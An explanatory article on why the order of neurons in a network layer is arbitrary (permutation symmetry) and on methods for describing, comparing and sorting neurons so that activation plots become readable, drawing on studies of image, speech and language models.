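# Visualising neural network activations when the order of neurons is arbitrary

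## Why the order of neurons carries no information

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or recorded speech, into an output, such as a label or a letter, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the rules it follows, by adjusting a very large number of internal values until the outputs are right often enough. One obvious way to study how a trained network does its task is to feed it an input and plot the numbers that one of its inner layers produces.

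A plot of an inner layer's activations usually looks like static. This is partly because there are so many numbers, but much of the problem is that their order is arbitrary, so neighbours in the plot are no more related than any other two numbers. Researchers have tried several ways to solve this. Most give each neuron a position on a line or a plane, placing similar neurons close together, and then draw the activity at those positions, as a weather map shows temperature.

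### Neurons, layers and channels

A *neuron*, or unit, is one element of a layer. For a given input, it outputs a single number, its *activation*. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant, the *bias*, and passes the sum through an *activation function*. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 1 and −1, and a bias of 0.5, the sum is −0.5, so the ReLU activation is 0. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the activations vary with the input.

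A *layer* is a set of neurons that all take the same numbers as input. The layers between the input and output are called *hidden* layers. In a *fully connected* layer, every neuron has a weight for each number the previous layer outputs.

Networks for images and sound often use *convolutional* layers instead. A small block of weights, called a filter, slides across the input and computes one activation at each position, using the same weights everywhere. The grid of activations that one filter produces is a *channel*. A layer with 128 filters produces 128 channels, and each is a rough map of where in the input the pattern its filter responds to appears.

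In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) note that single neurons often represent one intuitively meaningful feature (*monosemantic* neurons), but that many represent several unrelated features (*polysemantic* neurons).

### Permutation symmetry

Take one hidden layer. Write **x** for the list of numbers coming in, W for the incoming weights, **b** for the biases, φ for the activation function and V for the weights that lead on to the next layer. The activations of the layer are

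**h** = φ(**x**W + **b**)

and the next layer receives **h**V (plus its own biases, which play no part here).

Now for the reordering. A permutation matrix P is a square table of zeros with exactly one 1 in every row and every column. Multiplying a list by Pᵀ, which is P flipped about its diagonal, puts the entries in a new order. Multiplying by P afterwards puts them back, so the product PᵀP does nothing at all. Rochussen (2024), in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, derives the symmetry by slipping this do-nothing product in between the two layers:

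**h**V = (**h**Pᵀ)(PV)

On the right stand the same activations in a new order, together with outgoing weights in a matching new order. What remains is to get the network to produce the reordered activations by itself, and it can, because the activation function works on each entry separately. It makes no difference whether the shuffling happens before or after it:

**h**Pᵀ = φ(**x**W + **b**)Pᵀ = φ(**x**WPᵀ + **b**Pᵀ)

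So replacing the incoming weights W with WPᵀ, the biases **b** with **b**Pᵀ and the outgoing weights V with PV reorders the neurons without changing the network's output for any input. This property is called *permutation symmetry*.

For example, suppose three neurons have activations (5, 0, 2) and their weights to a neuron in the next layer are (1, −1, 3). That neuron receives 5×1 + 0×(−1) + 2×3 = 11. Let P have the rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which moves the third neuron to the front. The activations become (2, 5, 0), the weights become (3, 1, −1), and the sum is 2×3 + 5×1 + 0×(−1), which is still 11. Both lists must be reordered in the same way. Reordering only the activations would give 2×1 + 5×(−1) + 0×3 = −3, which would change what the network computes.

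Three neurons allow six orders. In general *n* neurons allow *n*! of them, that is, *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. For 16 neurons this comes to about 2 × 10¹³; a program that drew a million orders a second would need roughly eight months to get through them. For 128 neurons, still a small layer, the number is about 4 × 10²¹⁵. Each hidden layer has its own count and the counts multiply, so two layers of 16 already allow some 4 × 10²⁶ combinations. (If two neurons happen to have identical weights on both sides, swapping them gives back the very same network, and the count of distinct versions drops accordingly.)

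The order in which the computer stores the neurons is no more meaningful than any other. Training starts from random weights, and *Coloring the Black Box* (2019) attributes the arrangement of units within each layer to this random start. If the same random weights had been assigned to the neurons in a different order, ordinary training on the same data would have produced the same network with its neurons in that order. The usual training objective does not depend on a neuron's index, so training has no tendency to place similar neurons next to each other.

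### Reordering neurons is not rotating the space

One can think of a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Reordering the neurons relabels the axes. If the layer has an ordinary activation function, the axes themselves are not arbitrary, so one can't rotate the space freely.

In Rochussen's derivation, the first equation holds for any rotation R as well as for the permutation P, because a rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing. The second equation generally fails for rotations. For example, if two neurons have sums of (1, −1) before the activation function, ReLU turns these into (1, 0). Swapping the sums before applying ReLU gives (0, 1), the same result as swapping afterwards. Rotating the sums by 45 degrees gives roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, but applying ReLU first and then rotating gives roughly (0.71, 0.71). These results differ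 because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, while a rotation mixes their values.

So the set of neurons is fixed even though their order isn't. Reordering the neurons moves the same values to other places in the plot, whereas rotating the activation space makes each plotted value a weighted mixture of many neurons' activations. Such mixtures can be useful. Klindt and colleagues looked for meaningful directions in activation space that don't line up with single neurons, on the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons. No reordering can display such a direction as a single point, which is one reason polysemantic neurons limit what a map of neurons can show.

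### Which axes have an order

Many of the numbers in a network do have a meaningful order. The pixels of an image have rows and columns, a sound recording runs in time, and a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, has time along one axis and frequency along the other. This order comes from the world and the measuring device, and the network may not depend on it. A fully connected network would work just as well on scrambled pixels if its first-layer weights were scrambled the same way. But a person looking at a plot knows which pixels are neighbours. Krug's doctoral thesis, *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), can therefore show the weights of single first-layer neurons in a handwritten-digit classifier as small images, and pen strokes are visible in some of them.

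This no longer works in the second layer. A second-layer neuron has one weight for each first-layer neuron, and these weights have no order that a viewer could use to draw a picture. Krug attributes this to the absence of connections between neurons of the same layer. That seems right, but connections alone wouldn't be enough. If every neuron in a layer were connected to every other, one could still shuffle them all and carry the connections along. A pattern of connections that favoured some neighbours over others would give a neuron a place.

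In a convolutional layer, the order of the channels is arbitrary, but the order of positions within each channel is not. A filter produces a channel by sliding across the input, so a value at the top left of the channel corresponds to the top left of the input. Shuffling these positions would disrupt the next layer, whose filters combine neighbouring values. Channels 12 and 13, however, come from two filters that happen to have adjacent indices. They can be swapped as freely as two neurons in a fully connected layer, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match.

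| Axis | Does the order mean anything? |
|---|---|
| Rows and columns of an input image | Yes, position in the scene |
| Time and frequency in a spectrogram | Yes |
| Positions inside one channel | Yes, they follow the input |
| Neurons in a fully connected hidden layer | No |
| The list of channels in a hidden convolutional layer | No |

This partly explains why inspection gets harder with depth. *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (2018) displays all 32 channels of a second convolutional layer as pictures of a single cell, and reports that looking at channels directly works well in early layers, where the grids are large enough not to look too pixelated. The grids typically shrink in deeper layers. Krug adds that channels there become sparse and respond to more complicated patterns, so a plot shows where a filter responded but not what it responded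 to. More of the information then lies in *which* channels are active, and the channels have no meaningful order.

### A speech recogniser and a cap of electrodes

The speech recogniser that Krug and Stober studied over several years has both ordered and unordered axes. *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition* (Krug and Stober, 2018) describes a network that predicts letters from spectrograms with 128 frequency bands, where each prediction can draw on 206 time steps. The filters slide along time only, so the network treats the frequency bands as 128 input channels. Unusually for channels, these have an order, from low pitch to high. The first hidden layer turns the 128 by 206 input into a 256 by 80 output. The 80 are still steps in time, but the 256 are the outputs of 256 filters, which have no order. The largest layers have 2,048 filters.

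In *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2020), Krug and Stober averaged the network's responses over many recordings of the same speech sound and subtracted the average over all the data. They could read the resulting pictures directly at the input layer. The vowels written AA and AE shared a band of high intensity at around 700 Hz and differed in a second band, at around 1,200 Hz for one and 1,900 Hz for the other. The sound T appeared as a drop from high to low intensity across all frequencies. These are the patterns one would expect from phonetics. Krug and Stober gave up on visual inspection for the deeper layers, because there "neuron order does not have a meaning".

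Such a picture can still be read along the time axis, though not along the neuron axis. In every layer, including the deepest, Krug and Stober could see that the values shrank towards zero with distance from the moment that mattered most for the prediction. They took this as a sign that the network used less of its 206 time steps than it could.

*Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (Krug and Stober, 2019) also draws a comparison with brain research. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes at specified positions on the scalp. To display a recording, researchers draw the head from above, colour each electrode's position by its signal, and fill in the space between electrodes by interpolation. Viewers of the resulting topographic map can quickly see where activity is high and compare two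 maps side by side. Krug and Stober wanted the same kind of picture for their speech recogniser. They pointed out that this requires a topography of artificial neurons, which the network didn't have, so they trained a recogniser with its filters on a grid. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (Krug, Ratul and colleagues, 2022) later used the head map as a model for visualising networks that others had already trained without such a grid.

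The analogy with EEG is useful but imperfect. An electrode's position is a fact about the head, and the scalp between two electrodes has a real voltage that interpolation estimates. Artificial neurons have no such positions, so anyone drawing a head map of a network has to invent them, and there is nothing to measure between two neurons. The network's activations are available exactly, however, whereas an EEG electrode records a blurred mixture of signals that has passed through the skull.

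### What the arbitrary order hides

Even when the order of neurons is arbitrary, one can look up what neuron 73 does for a given input or find the ten most active neurons. The order also doesn't affect calculations that treat all neurons alike. For instance, one can compare two inputs by multiplying their activations neuron by neuron and adding up the products. For (5, 0, 2) and (4, 1, 2) this gives 20 + 0 + 4 = 24, and for the same lists reordered as (2, 5, 0) and (2, 4, 1) it gives 4 + 20 + 0 = 24. More generally, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) state in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that the full table of such similarities between inputs is a sum of one contribution per neuron, so it doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. Krug and Stober used calculations of this sort to group speech sounds by the network's responses,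 and found recognisable families of sounds from the tenth of its eleven layers on.

What gets lost is anything that depends on seeing neighbours together. Here is an invented layer of eight neurons and its activations for two inputs, first in stored order and then with neurons 1, 3, 5 and 8 moved to the front:

| Input | Stored order | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 0 8 1 9 0 1 8 | 9 8 9 8 0 1 0 1 |
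| B | 0 9 1 8 1 9 8 0 | 0 1 1 0 9 8 9 8 |

Both sides show the same numbers. On the right, it is easy to see two groups of neurons that trade places between the inputs. On the left, the reader has to check the columns one by one to find them, which is manageable for eight neurons but impractical for 2,048. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2016 paper on a visual analysis tool, describes a similar problem with a design that displayed activations as a matrix of neurons against classes. The experts who tried it liked the overview, but their main concern was that it couldn't reveal groups with similar activations, so the developers wrote an algorithm to reorder the rows.

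Arbitrary neuron order is an even bigger problem when comparing two networks. Within one network, neuron 73 is the same neuron for every input, but it has no particular correspondence to neuron 73 in a second network trained from a different random start. Comparing the two networks' activation plots by index is therefore meaningless.

Reordering isn't the only change that leaves a network's function the same. In a ReLU network, one can also double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. In the three-neuron example, the activation 5 then becomes 10 and its outgoing weight becomes 0.5, so the sum is still 11. Unlike reordering, this changes the similarities between inputs. Theiss and colleagues show that networks with one hidden layer and spare neurons can compute exactly the same function and yet have nearly uncorrelated tables of similarities. A picture of activations,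 however well arranged, therefore shows only one particular trained network, and a neuron's brightness in it depends partly on arbitrary scaling.

### There is no original arrangement to find

There is research on unshuffling neurons, but it addresses a different problem from visualisation. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) start from a network whose owner has hidden a signature in its weights to prove ownership. A thief can shuffle the neurons without changing how the network works, but the signature is then no longer where the owner's software checks for it, so the owner needs to recover the original order.

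De Sousa Trias and colleagues tried to restore the original order of shuffled neurons in VGG-16, an image classifier they had trained on a standard set of small photographs, and found several obvious methods fragile. Ranking the neurons by the size of their weights failed because the sizes were too close together. The smallest gap was around 0.00001, so even slight rounding of the weights changed the ranking. They also tried a learned input meant to tell all the neurons apart by their responses, but it placed only 10 per cent of them correctly after the network had received 1 per cent of extra training. The method that worked compared each neuron's weights in the original network with those of every neuron in the shuffled copy and picked the closest match. It put every neuron back in its place, even after some further training of the copy.

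The method needs the original network as a reference, and it restores the order the neurons had before the theft. That order was arbitrary, so even if the owner recovers it perfectly, a plot of the activations will show the same noise as it did when training ended.

Building a network whose neurons can't change places doesn't make their order informative either. Rochussen did this to help with Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over possible weights instead of one fixed setting. Permutation symmetry gives that distribution an enormous number of identical peaks, which approximate methods handle poorly. Fixing certain weights at chosen values removes the symmetry, because each neuron then has its own pattern of fixed connections and no two can swap. In a small test with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the most thorough version reduced the prediction error from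 0.115 to 0.076. Fixing the weights ties each index to one neuron, but neuron 12 still needn't resemble neuron 13, so a plot in that order would be no easier to read.

Arranging neurons readably requires some measure of how similar two neurons are, and different measures will produce different layouts. None of these layouts is the true one, though one may suit a particular purpose better than another.

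## Describing what each neuron does before placing it

To place similar neurons together, one first has to describe each neuron with a list of numbers and choose a rule for comparing two lists. A layout algorithm receives only these lists, or the similarities between them, so whatever they leave out can't affect the map.

Most researchers describe a neuron by its incoming weights, its activations for individual inputs, or its average activation for each of several groups of inputs.

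### Weights, single inputs or groups of inputs

Incoming weights are the easiest to get, because they are already part of the trained network and require no data. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) clustered the neurons of several image classifiers using only the weights between them. Activations take longer to collect. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) needed about 25 hours on one graphics card to find the texts that produced each neuron's highest and lowest activations.

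A neuron's weights determine how it would respond to any input, but they don't show which inputs actually occur. Suppose two first-layer neurons always have the same activation on real data. One second-layer neuron has weights (1, 0), so it takes input only from the first, and another has weights (0, 1), so it takes input only from the second. These two second-layer neurons always respond identically on real data, even though their weights have nothing in common.

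Comparing activations over individual inputs would reveal this. With 10,000 inputs, each neuron has a list of 10,000 activations. The usual measure of similarity between two lists is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if plotting one neuron's activations against the other's gives a rising straight line and −1 if it gives a falling one. *Convergent Learning* (2015) uses correlation because it doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, and found that a more general measure of statistical dependence gave similar results. Hod and colleagues instead correlated the ranks of the activations, since they saw no reason to expect straight-line relations between neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) still uses Pearson correlation to match neurons between two models.

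Mapping neurons by the correlations between their activations requires no labels. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) does this with photographs of house numbers, and the map shows neurons specialising in particular digits. But neurons with related roles don't always respond to the same individual inputs. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examines neurons that are selective for semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom. Over individual samples, the average correlation was only about 0.24 between neurons selective for the same role, compared with 0.10 between neurons selective for different roles. A map based on these correlations would group the neurons for each role only loosely.

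Averaging over groups of inputs makes such shared preferences easier to see, and it shortens the list from one number per input to one per group. *ActiVis* (2017), a visual tool for large industrial models, already averaged activations over subsets of inputs that the user picked. However, someone has to choose the groups, and averaging hides any variation within a group.

Hod and colleagues compared clusters of neurons based on weights with clusters based on activations over individual inputs. For each cluster, they measured how much accuracy fell when they switched it off and how strongly a single artificial image could excite all its neurons at once. They then took the same measurements for 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. Overall, there was no clear difference between the two methods, though results varied between networks. In a classifier of small photographs,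 one image could excite a typical activation-based cluster roughly twice as strongly as a random set, while weight-based clusters did about as well as random sets or worse. In VGG-19, a larger classifier, weight-based clusters did slightly better than activation-based ones. These tests measure the quality of the clusters, not which neurons they contain, so the two methods could still produce quite different maps.

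### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Incoming weights and activations both concern what makes a neuron respond. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) call this upstream information, and call information about how the neuron affects the output downstream. They clustered the hidden neurons of 249 small digit classifiers using four kinds of similarity, each measured with and without rescaling for the neurons' strength, which gave eight measures in all. The two upstream kinds were how two neurons' activations vary together across inputs and whether the neurons are sensitive to the same pixels. The two downstream kinds were whether changes in two neurons move the outputs in the same way and how far one neuron's effect on the training error depends on the other.

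Lange and colleagues found little agreement between the upstream and downstream measures, though they had expected all eight to agree. Measures within each family mostly produced similar clusters. The split between the families also existed in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. So a map based on activations may place two neurons side by side because both respond to round strokes, even if one raises the network's score for the digit 0 and the other lowers it.

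*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) raises a similar concern about attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. According to the paper, heads can be active together merely because they add a similar signal that the rest of the network then cancels out. Its remedy is to switch off each proposed group and check that this does more damage than switching off random heads.

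### Computing a neuron activation profile

A *neuron activation profile*, or NAP, is a table of each neuron's average activation for each group of inputs, minus its average over all groups. Krug and Stober first published the method with René Knaebel in 2018. They adapted it from EEG research, where scientists repeat a stimulus many times, line up the recordings at the moment of the stimulus and average them so unrelated brain activity cancels out. In a network, averaging removes differences between individual inputs and keeps what the group has in common.

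The procedure for a fully connected layer has five steps:

1. Choose the groups of inputs. They are often the classes that the network predicts, but they don't have to be.
2. Run the inputs through the network and record the layer's activations.
3. For each neuron, average the activations within each group.
4. For each neuron, subtract the average of its group averages.
5. Stack the results into a table with one row per group and one column per neuron.

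Step 4 gives every group the same influence on the baseline. An alternative is to subtract the average over all inputs, but Krug warns that in an unbalanced data set this average is close to that of the largest group, so the profile would effectively compare everything with that group.

For a channel, Krug and colleagues average and subtract at each position of its grid, flatten the grid for each group into a list, and then concatenate the lists for all groups. A channel with a 5 by 5 grid and ten groups therefore gets 250 numbers. This keeps two channels apart if one responds at the top of the image and the other at the bottom. (Colouring the finished map does require a single number per channel, but that is a separate step.)

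Krug also describes a variant that weights the profile by how sensitive the network's prediction is to each activation. It averages the size of this sensitivity over the group, rescales the averages to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the profile by them, so activations that hardly affect the prediction shrink towards zero.

### Comparing two neurons

Here are five invented neurons and three groups. Neuron E responds exactly ten times as strongly as neuron A.

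| Neuron | Average in each group | After subtraction | Cosine similarity to A | Euclidean distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0, 0) | (4, −2, −2) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (5, 1, 0) | (3, −1, −2) | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| C | (0, 4, 2) | (−2, 2, 0) | −0.87 | 7.5 |
| D | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | undefined | 4.9 |
| E | (60, 0, 0) | (40, −20, −20) | 1 | 44.1 |

*Cosine similarity* measures whether two lists have the same pattern, regardless of how large their values are. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For A and B, the products add up to 12 + 2 + 4 = 18 and the lengths are √24 and √14, which gives 0.98. A and C have a similarity of −0.87 because they mostly prefer opposite groups.

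ReLU activations are never negative, so without the subtraction in step 4, the cosine similarity of the averages couldn't be negative either. A and C would score 0, and A and D would score 0.58 even though D doesn't distinguish the groups.

After the subtraction, each neuron's list averages zero, so the cosine similarity of two neurons equals the Pearson correlation of their raw group averages. Krug states the same equality for comparisons between groups, but it usually doesn't hold there because a group's values don't have to average zero. For example, the first group's values for A to D are (4, 3, −2, 0), which average 1.25.

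Neuron D's cosine similarity to any other neuron is undefined, because the formula divides by the length of D's profile, which is zero. D may be inactive or equally active for every input, or it may respond to something that varies within the groups. The layout needs a rule for such neurons, such as leaving them out or putting them in a separate area. The rule should apply to any neuron whose profile is shorter than some threshold, because sampling noise can give D a profile slightly longer than zero. For example, if D's averages came out as (2.01, 1.99, 2.00), subtracting their mean would leave (0.01, −0.01, 0). The cosine similarity between D and A would then be 0.87, and the layout would place them close together.

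*Euclidean distance*, the straight-line distance between two lists, works for D but mixes pattern with strength. By this measure, A is much closer to C, which has nearly the opposite pattern, than to E, which has the same pattern. This is a problem because part of a ReLU neuron's strength comes from arbitrary scaling. Cosine similarity ignores this scaling, so it is usually better for finding neurons with the same preferences. Lange and colleagues report a counterargument that strongly varying activations matter more to what a network learns and so should count for more. In their own experiments, rescaling for strength usually made little difference to the clusters. Krug and colleagues use cosine similarity in some of their layout methods and Euclidean distance in another.

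The sign of the similarity also matters. Hod and colleagues squared their correlations, and Lange and colleagues took absolute values, so both would treat A and C as similar. That makes sense for finding neurons that are related to the same subject. But on a map coloured by activation, it would put strongly active neurons next to strongly inactive ones and break up the regions that a viewer is supposed to see.

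### When an average represents its group

Krug's dissertation tests how well averaging works, mostly on input-layer profiles, which a viewer can check by eye. Averaging requires the inputs to line up. When Krug placed handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images, at random positions in a frame twice as wide and twice as high, the averages contained no useful information about the digits. Krug then shifted each image so that the point to which the network's prediction was most sensitive lay at the centre. The shapes of 0 and 1 became recognisable, and 3 and 4 did so after subtraction. The 7 appeared twice in overlapping positions because the images had lined up at two different points, and the 9 remained unrecognisable.

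Krug used TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings annotated with the timing of each speech sound, to measure how often this alignment was correct. In a six-layer speech recogniser, the predicted sound was at the centre of only 3.7 per cent of the excerpts before alignment and 59.3 per cent afterwards. For a twelve-layer recogniser, the figure rose from 3.6 to only 38.8 per cent. The maximum possible was 93.6 per cent, because the predicted sound didn't occur in the remaining excerpts. Krug suspects overfitting, which is consistent with the deeper network making fewer errors on its training data but more on new recordings. The alignment depends on the network having learned sensible features, so Krug recommends using known positions where they are available.

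*Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) does use known positions, with a label for the speech sound at each moment of a recording. It also counts how often a neuron is among the most active 1 per cent while a given sound is present, instead of taking an average. This prevents a few very large activations from dominating the result but discards all differences below the cut-off.

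Even when inputs are well aligned, their average can be blurry if the group is too varied. Krug gives the example of musical instruments, which have no feature common to all of them, so averaging them removes the features of each instrument along with the differences between individual pictures. Splitting the group into more uniform subgroups helps. A clustering algorithm can do this automatically, but the result depends on which layer's activations it uses. Early layers represent only simple patterns, and late ones may reflect little more than the classes.

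Varied groups also require more examples. For the digit 0, Krug compared averages over random subsets with the average over all of roughly 6,000 images. When the digits were centred, an average over about 1 per cent of the images looked the same as the full average. When the digits were randomly placed, matching the full average took 10 per cent of the images with alignment. Without alignment, only the largest subset Krug tried, 56 per cent, came close.

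Krug then used TIMIT to test whether to take a fixed percentage or a fixed number of examples from each group. The groups were speech sounds with between 99 and 23,556 examples each. Errors were similar across groups when the same number of examples was taken from each, but larger groups mostly had smaller errors when the same percentage was taken. The accuracy of an average depends mainly on how many examples go into it, and ten per cent is about 10 examples for the smallest group but more than 2,300 for the largest. A fixed number is therefore the better choice, though Krug found no single number that suits every data set. The variation within a group had no clear effect, but all the speech sounds varied by similar amounts, so the test couldn't have shown much of an effect.

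### The groups determine what a map can show

Suppose the three groups in the example are cats, dogs and birds, and neuron D responds to dark backgrounds. Half the pictures of each animal have a dark background. D's activation is 4 for those pictures and 0 for the rest, so it averages 2 for every animal and its profile is flat. Grouping the same pictures by background instead changes D's profile to (2, −2). If neurons A, B and C respond only to the animals, their profiles become flat.

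Leaving out a group can change the similarities just as much. Without the first group, the raw averages of B and C are (1, 0) and (4, 2), which become (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1) after subtraction. Their cosine similarity rises from −0.76 to 1. Neuron A, which responded only to the missing group, becomes flat. With only two groups, every profile has the form (*x*, −*x*), so the cosine similarity of any two responsive neurons is either 1 or −1, and finer distinctions require more groups.

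Neurons may not be organised by the network's classes, even though classes are the most convenient groups to use. Hod and colleagues found that their clusters of neurons tended to respond to common features of the input, but found almost no significant evidence that clusters specialised in particular classes.

Groups can also differ in more ways than their names suggest. *Language Unalignability* (2026) describes the neurons of a language model by how often they fire on text in different languages. The text in Yami, a language of Taiwan, came from the model's training data, while the text in the other languages came from general collections. As the paper acknowledges, the firing rates for Yami therefore reflect the content of that text as well as the language.

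A useful check is to repeat the procedure with random groups. Krug, Olson and Stober did this in *Visualizing Bias in Activations of Deep Neural Networks as Topographic Maps* (2023), using photographs of faces grouped by age, gender and race. The random groups also produced patterns, but their differences from the average were weaker than those of the real groups. Cosine similarity doesn't measure the strength of a profile, so on its own it can't distinguish such chance patterns from real ones.

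## Sorting neurons along a line

The simplest way to arrange a layer's neurons is to make a table of their average activations, with one row per neuron and one column per group of inputs, and reorder the rows so that neurons with similar responses form visible blocks.

### Sorting by preferred class

One rule is to group neurons by the class for which each has its highest average activation. *Coloring the Black Box* does this for a handwritten-digit classifier with twelve hidden layers of 200 neurons each.

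The method estimates the averages using a second network, an autoencoder, which learns to compress all 2,400 activations into two numbers and reconstruct them. For each digit, the method averages the two numbers and reconstructs the activations from the result. The reason given in the paper is that calculating the averages from the full probability distribution of so many activations would be impractical. Averaging the recorded activations directly, as for a neuron activation profile, does not require that distribution, is simpler, and avoids reconstruction errors.

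In the sorted picture, each digit has a bright streak through the layers at its own position. Some neurons near the streak have negative activations, many more have activations near zero, and a scattered few are weakly active for every digit.

The sorting rule guarantees part of this picture, because a neuron goes in the block for 3 only if its average is higher for 3 than for any other digit. Even if the averages were random numbers from a bell curve, a neuron's highest average out of ten would typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so every digit would still get a brighter block. *Coloring the Black Box* found blocks of roughly equal size and suggests that this is because the data set contains similar numbers of each digit, but random averages would also produce blocks of about the same size.

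The pictures for single images are better evidence, because sorting by averages doesn't determine how the network responds to one particular image. A 6 that the network mistook for a 4 activated the neurons for both digits. A 4 that it mistook for a 2 produced only weak activity.

This rule uses only each neuron's highest average, so it places a neuron that responds almost equally to 3 and 8 under only one of them. It also doesn't specify the order of neurons within a block.

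### Sorting by similarity

CNNVis, the visual analysis tool in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compares whole rows instead. It looks for the order with the largest sum of cosine similarities between neighbouring neurons. The column order stays fixed so that users can compare groups of neurons.

Here are five invented neurons with their average activations for three classes:

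| Neuron | Cats | Dogs | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Neurons 1 and 3 have a cosine similarity of 0.8, as do neurons 2 and 5. Neuron 4 has a similarity of 0.6 to both 1 and 5, and neurons 1 and 5 have a similarity of 0.36. All other pairs have a similarity of 0.

| Sorting rule | Order | Similarities between neighbours | Sum |
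|---|---|---|---|
| Stored order | 1 2 3 4 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Preferred class | 1 3 4 2 5 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Similarity | 3 1 4 5 2 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | 2.8 |

Sorting neurons by class groups them correctly, but sorting them by similarity also places those with mixed preferences between the groups. Preferences then change gradually along the line, from cats to dogs to birds.

Five neurons have only 120 possible orders, so a computer can try them all, but twenty have about 2 × 10¹⁸, which is too many to try. CNNVis uses the Held–Karp algorithm, originally a method for finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The algorithm builds up the order one neuron at a time. For each set of neurons and each choice of last neuron, it keeps only the highest-scoring arrangement. For example, among arrangements of neurons 1, 3 and 4 that end in 4, the order 3 1 4 scores 1.4 and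 the order 1 3 4 scores 0.8. The algorithm can discard 1 3 4 because adding the same neurons after the 4 would raise both scores equally.

This method always finds the best order, but the number of sets doubles with every extra neuron, and the work for *n* neurons grows as *n*² × 2ⁿ. At a billion steps per second, ordering 20 neurons would take less than half a second, 30 would take 16 minutes, and 40 would take 20 days, while CNNVis may have to order hundreds.

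It therefore splits a large group into sub-clusters of similar neurons, runs Held–Karp on each one, and merges the results into one order. Ten sub-clusters of 20 neurons would need only about 4 × 10⁹ steps. However, the final order may not be the best one. If the five neurons above fall into the sub-clusters {1, 3} and {2, 4, 5}, the best orders within them are 3 1 (or 1 3, which scores the same) and 4 5 2. Joining 3 1 to 4 5 2 gives the best overall order, but joining 1 3 to 4 5 2 lowers the sum to 2.2.

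One expert used CNNVis to examine an image classifier with four times as many neurons per layer as the original. The wider classifier made more errors on new images than the original, despite a much lower training error. In its early layers, the expert found many neurons with almost identical rows, which suggested that some were redundant.

A more basic weakness is that the sum counts only immediate neighbours, so it does nothing to keep fairly similar neurons within a few places of each other. *Rastermap* (Stringer, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method for sorting recordings of brain cells. The method first groups the cells into about 100 clusters, then moves runs of clusters around until similarity falls off smoothly with distance along the line, with an adjustable bonus for immediate neighbours. Finally, it creates ten positions for each cluster and assigns each cell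 to the position whose activity it matches best. Sorting tens of thousands of cells takes less than two minutes.

Stringer and colleagues also applied Rastermap to artificial networks trained to play Atari video games. In a racing game called Enduro, the sorted plot showed mostly separate groups of neurons for day, night, fog and ice. In Pong, it showed sequences of activity that repeated with each volley, with different neurons active when the ball moved left than when it moved right.

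Sorted plots are useful for finding such patterns but risky for measuring them, because sorting can itself create patterns. *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics* (2026), a study of brain recordings, used Rastermap only for display and did all quantitative analysis on the unsorted data.

### Sorting a language model by language, topic and archetype

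In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) sorted over a million neurons. Nordfors mainly studied Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 64 layers. Each layer has 17,408 neurons in its feed-forward block, which processes each word or word fragment separately. Nordfors wanted to know whether the model represents *archetypes* separately from topics such as ecology and from languages such as Spanish. Archetypes are patterns of relationships, such as tipping points, that occur in many fields.

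Each neuron has three scores, for language, archetype and topic. Nordfors turns them into a colour, with blue for language, red for archetype and green for topic, and sorts the neurons in each layer by hue. Each sorted layer becomes one column of a single picture.

In the picture, language is strongest in the first and last layers, archetypes in the middle layers, and topics in the layers between those. Nordfors reports the same arrangement in 30 models from eleven families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In the Gemma 4 models, it appears only in the first layers, and the later layers show little archetype or topic structure. Nordfors suggests that this is because those models also process images and sound. Published training snapshots of OLMo-2-7B show that the archetype band had formed by 51 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training text. The band became sharper up to 500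 billion tokens and then stopped changing, although training continued to 3,896 billion.

Sorting by hue always produces a smooth run from blue through red to green within each column, even if the scores are random. It doesn't create the differences between the layers' columns. If someone shuffled the scores among all the neurons in the model, every column would still have coloured bands, but the columns would all look alike and the sandwich would disappear.

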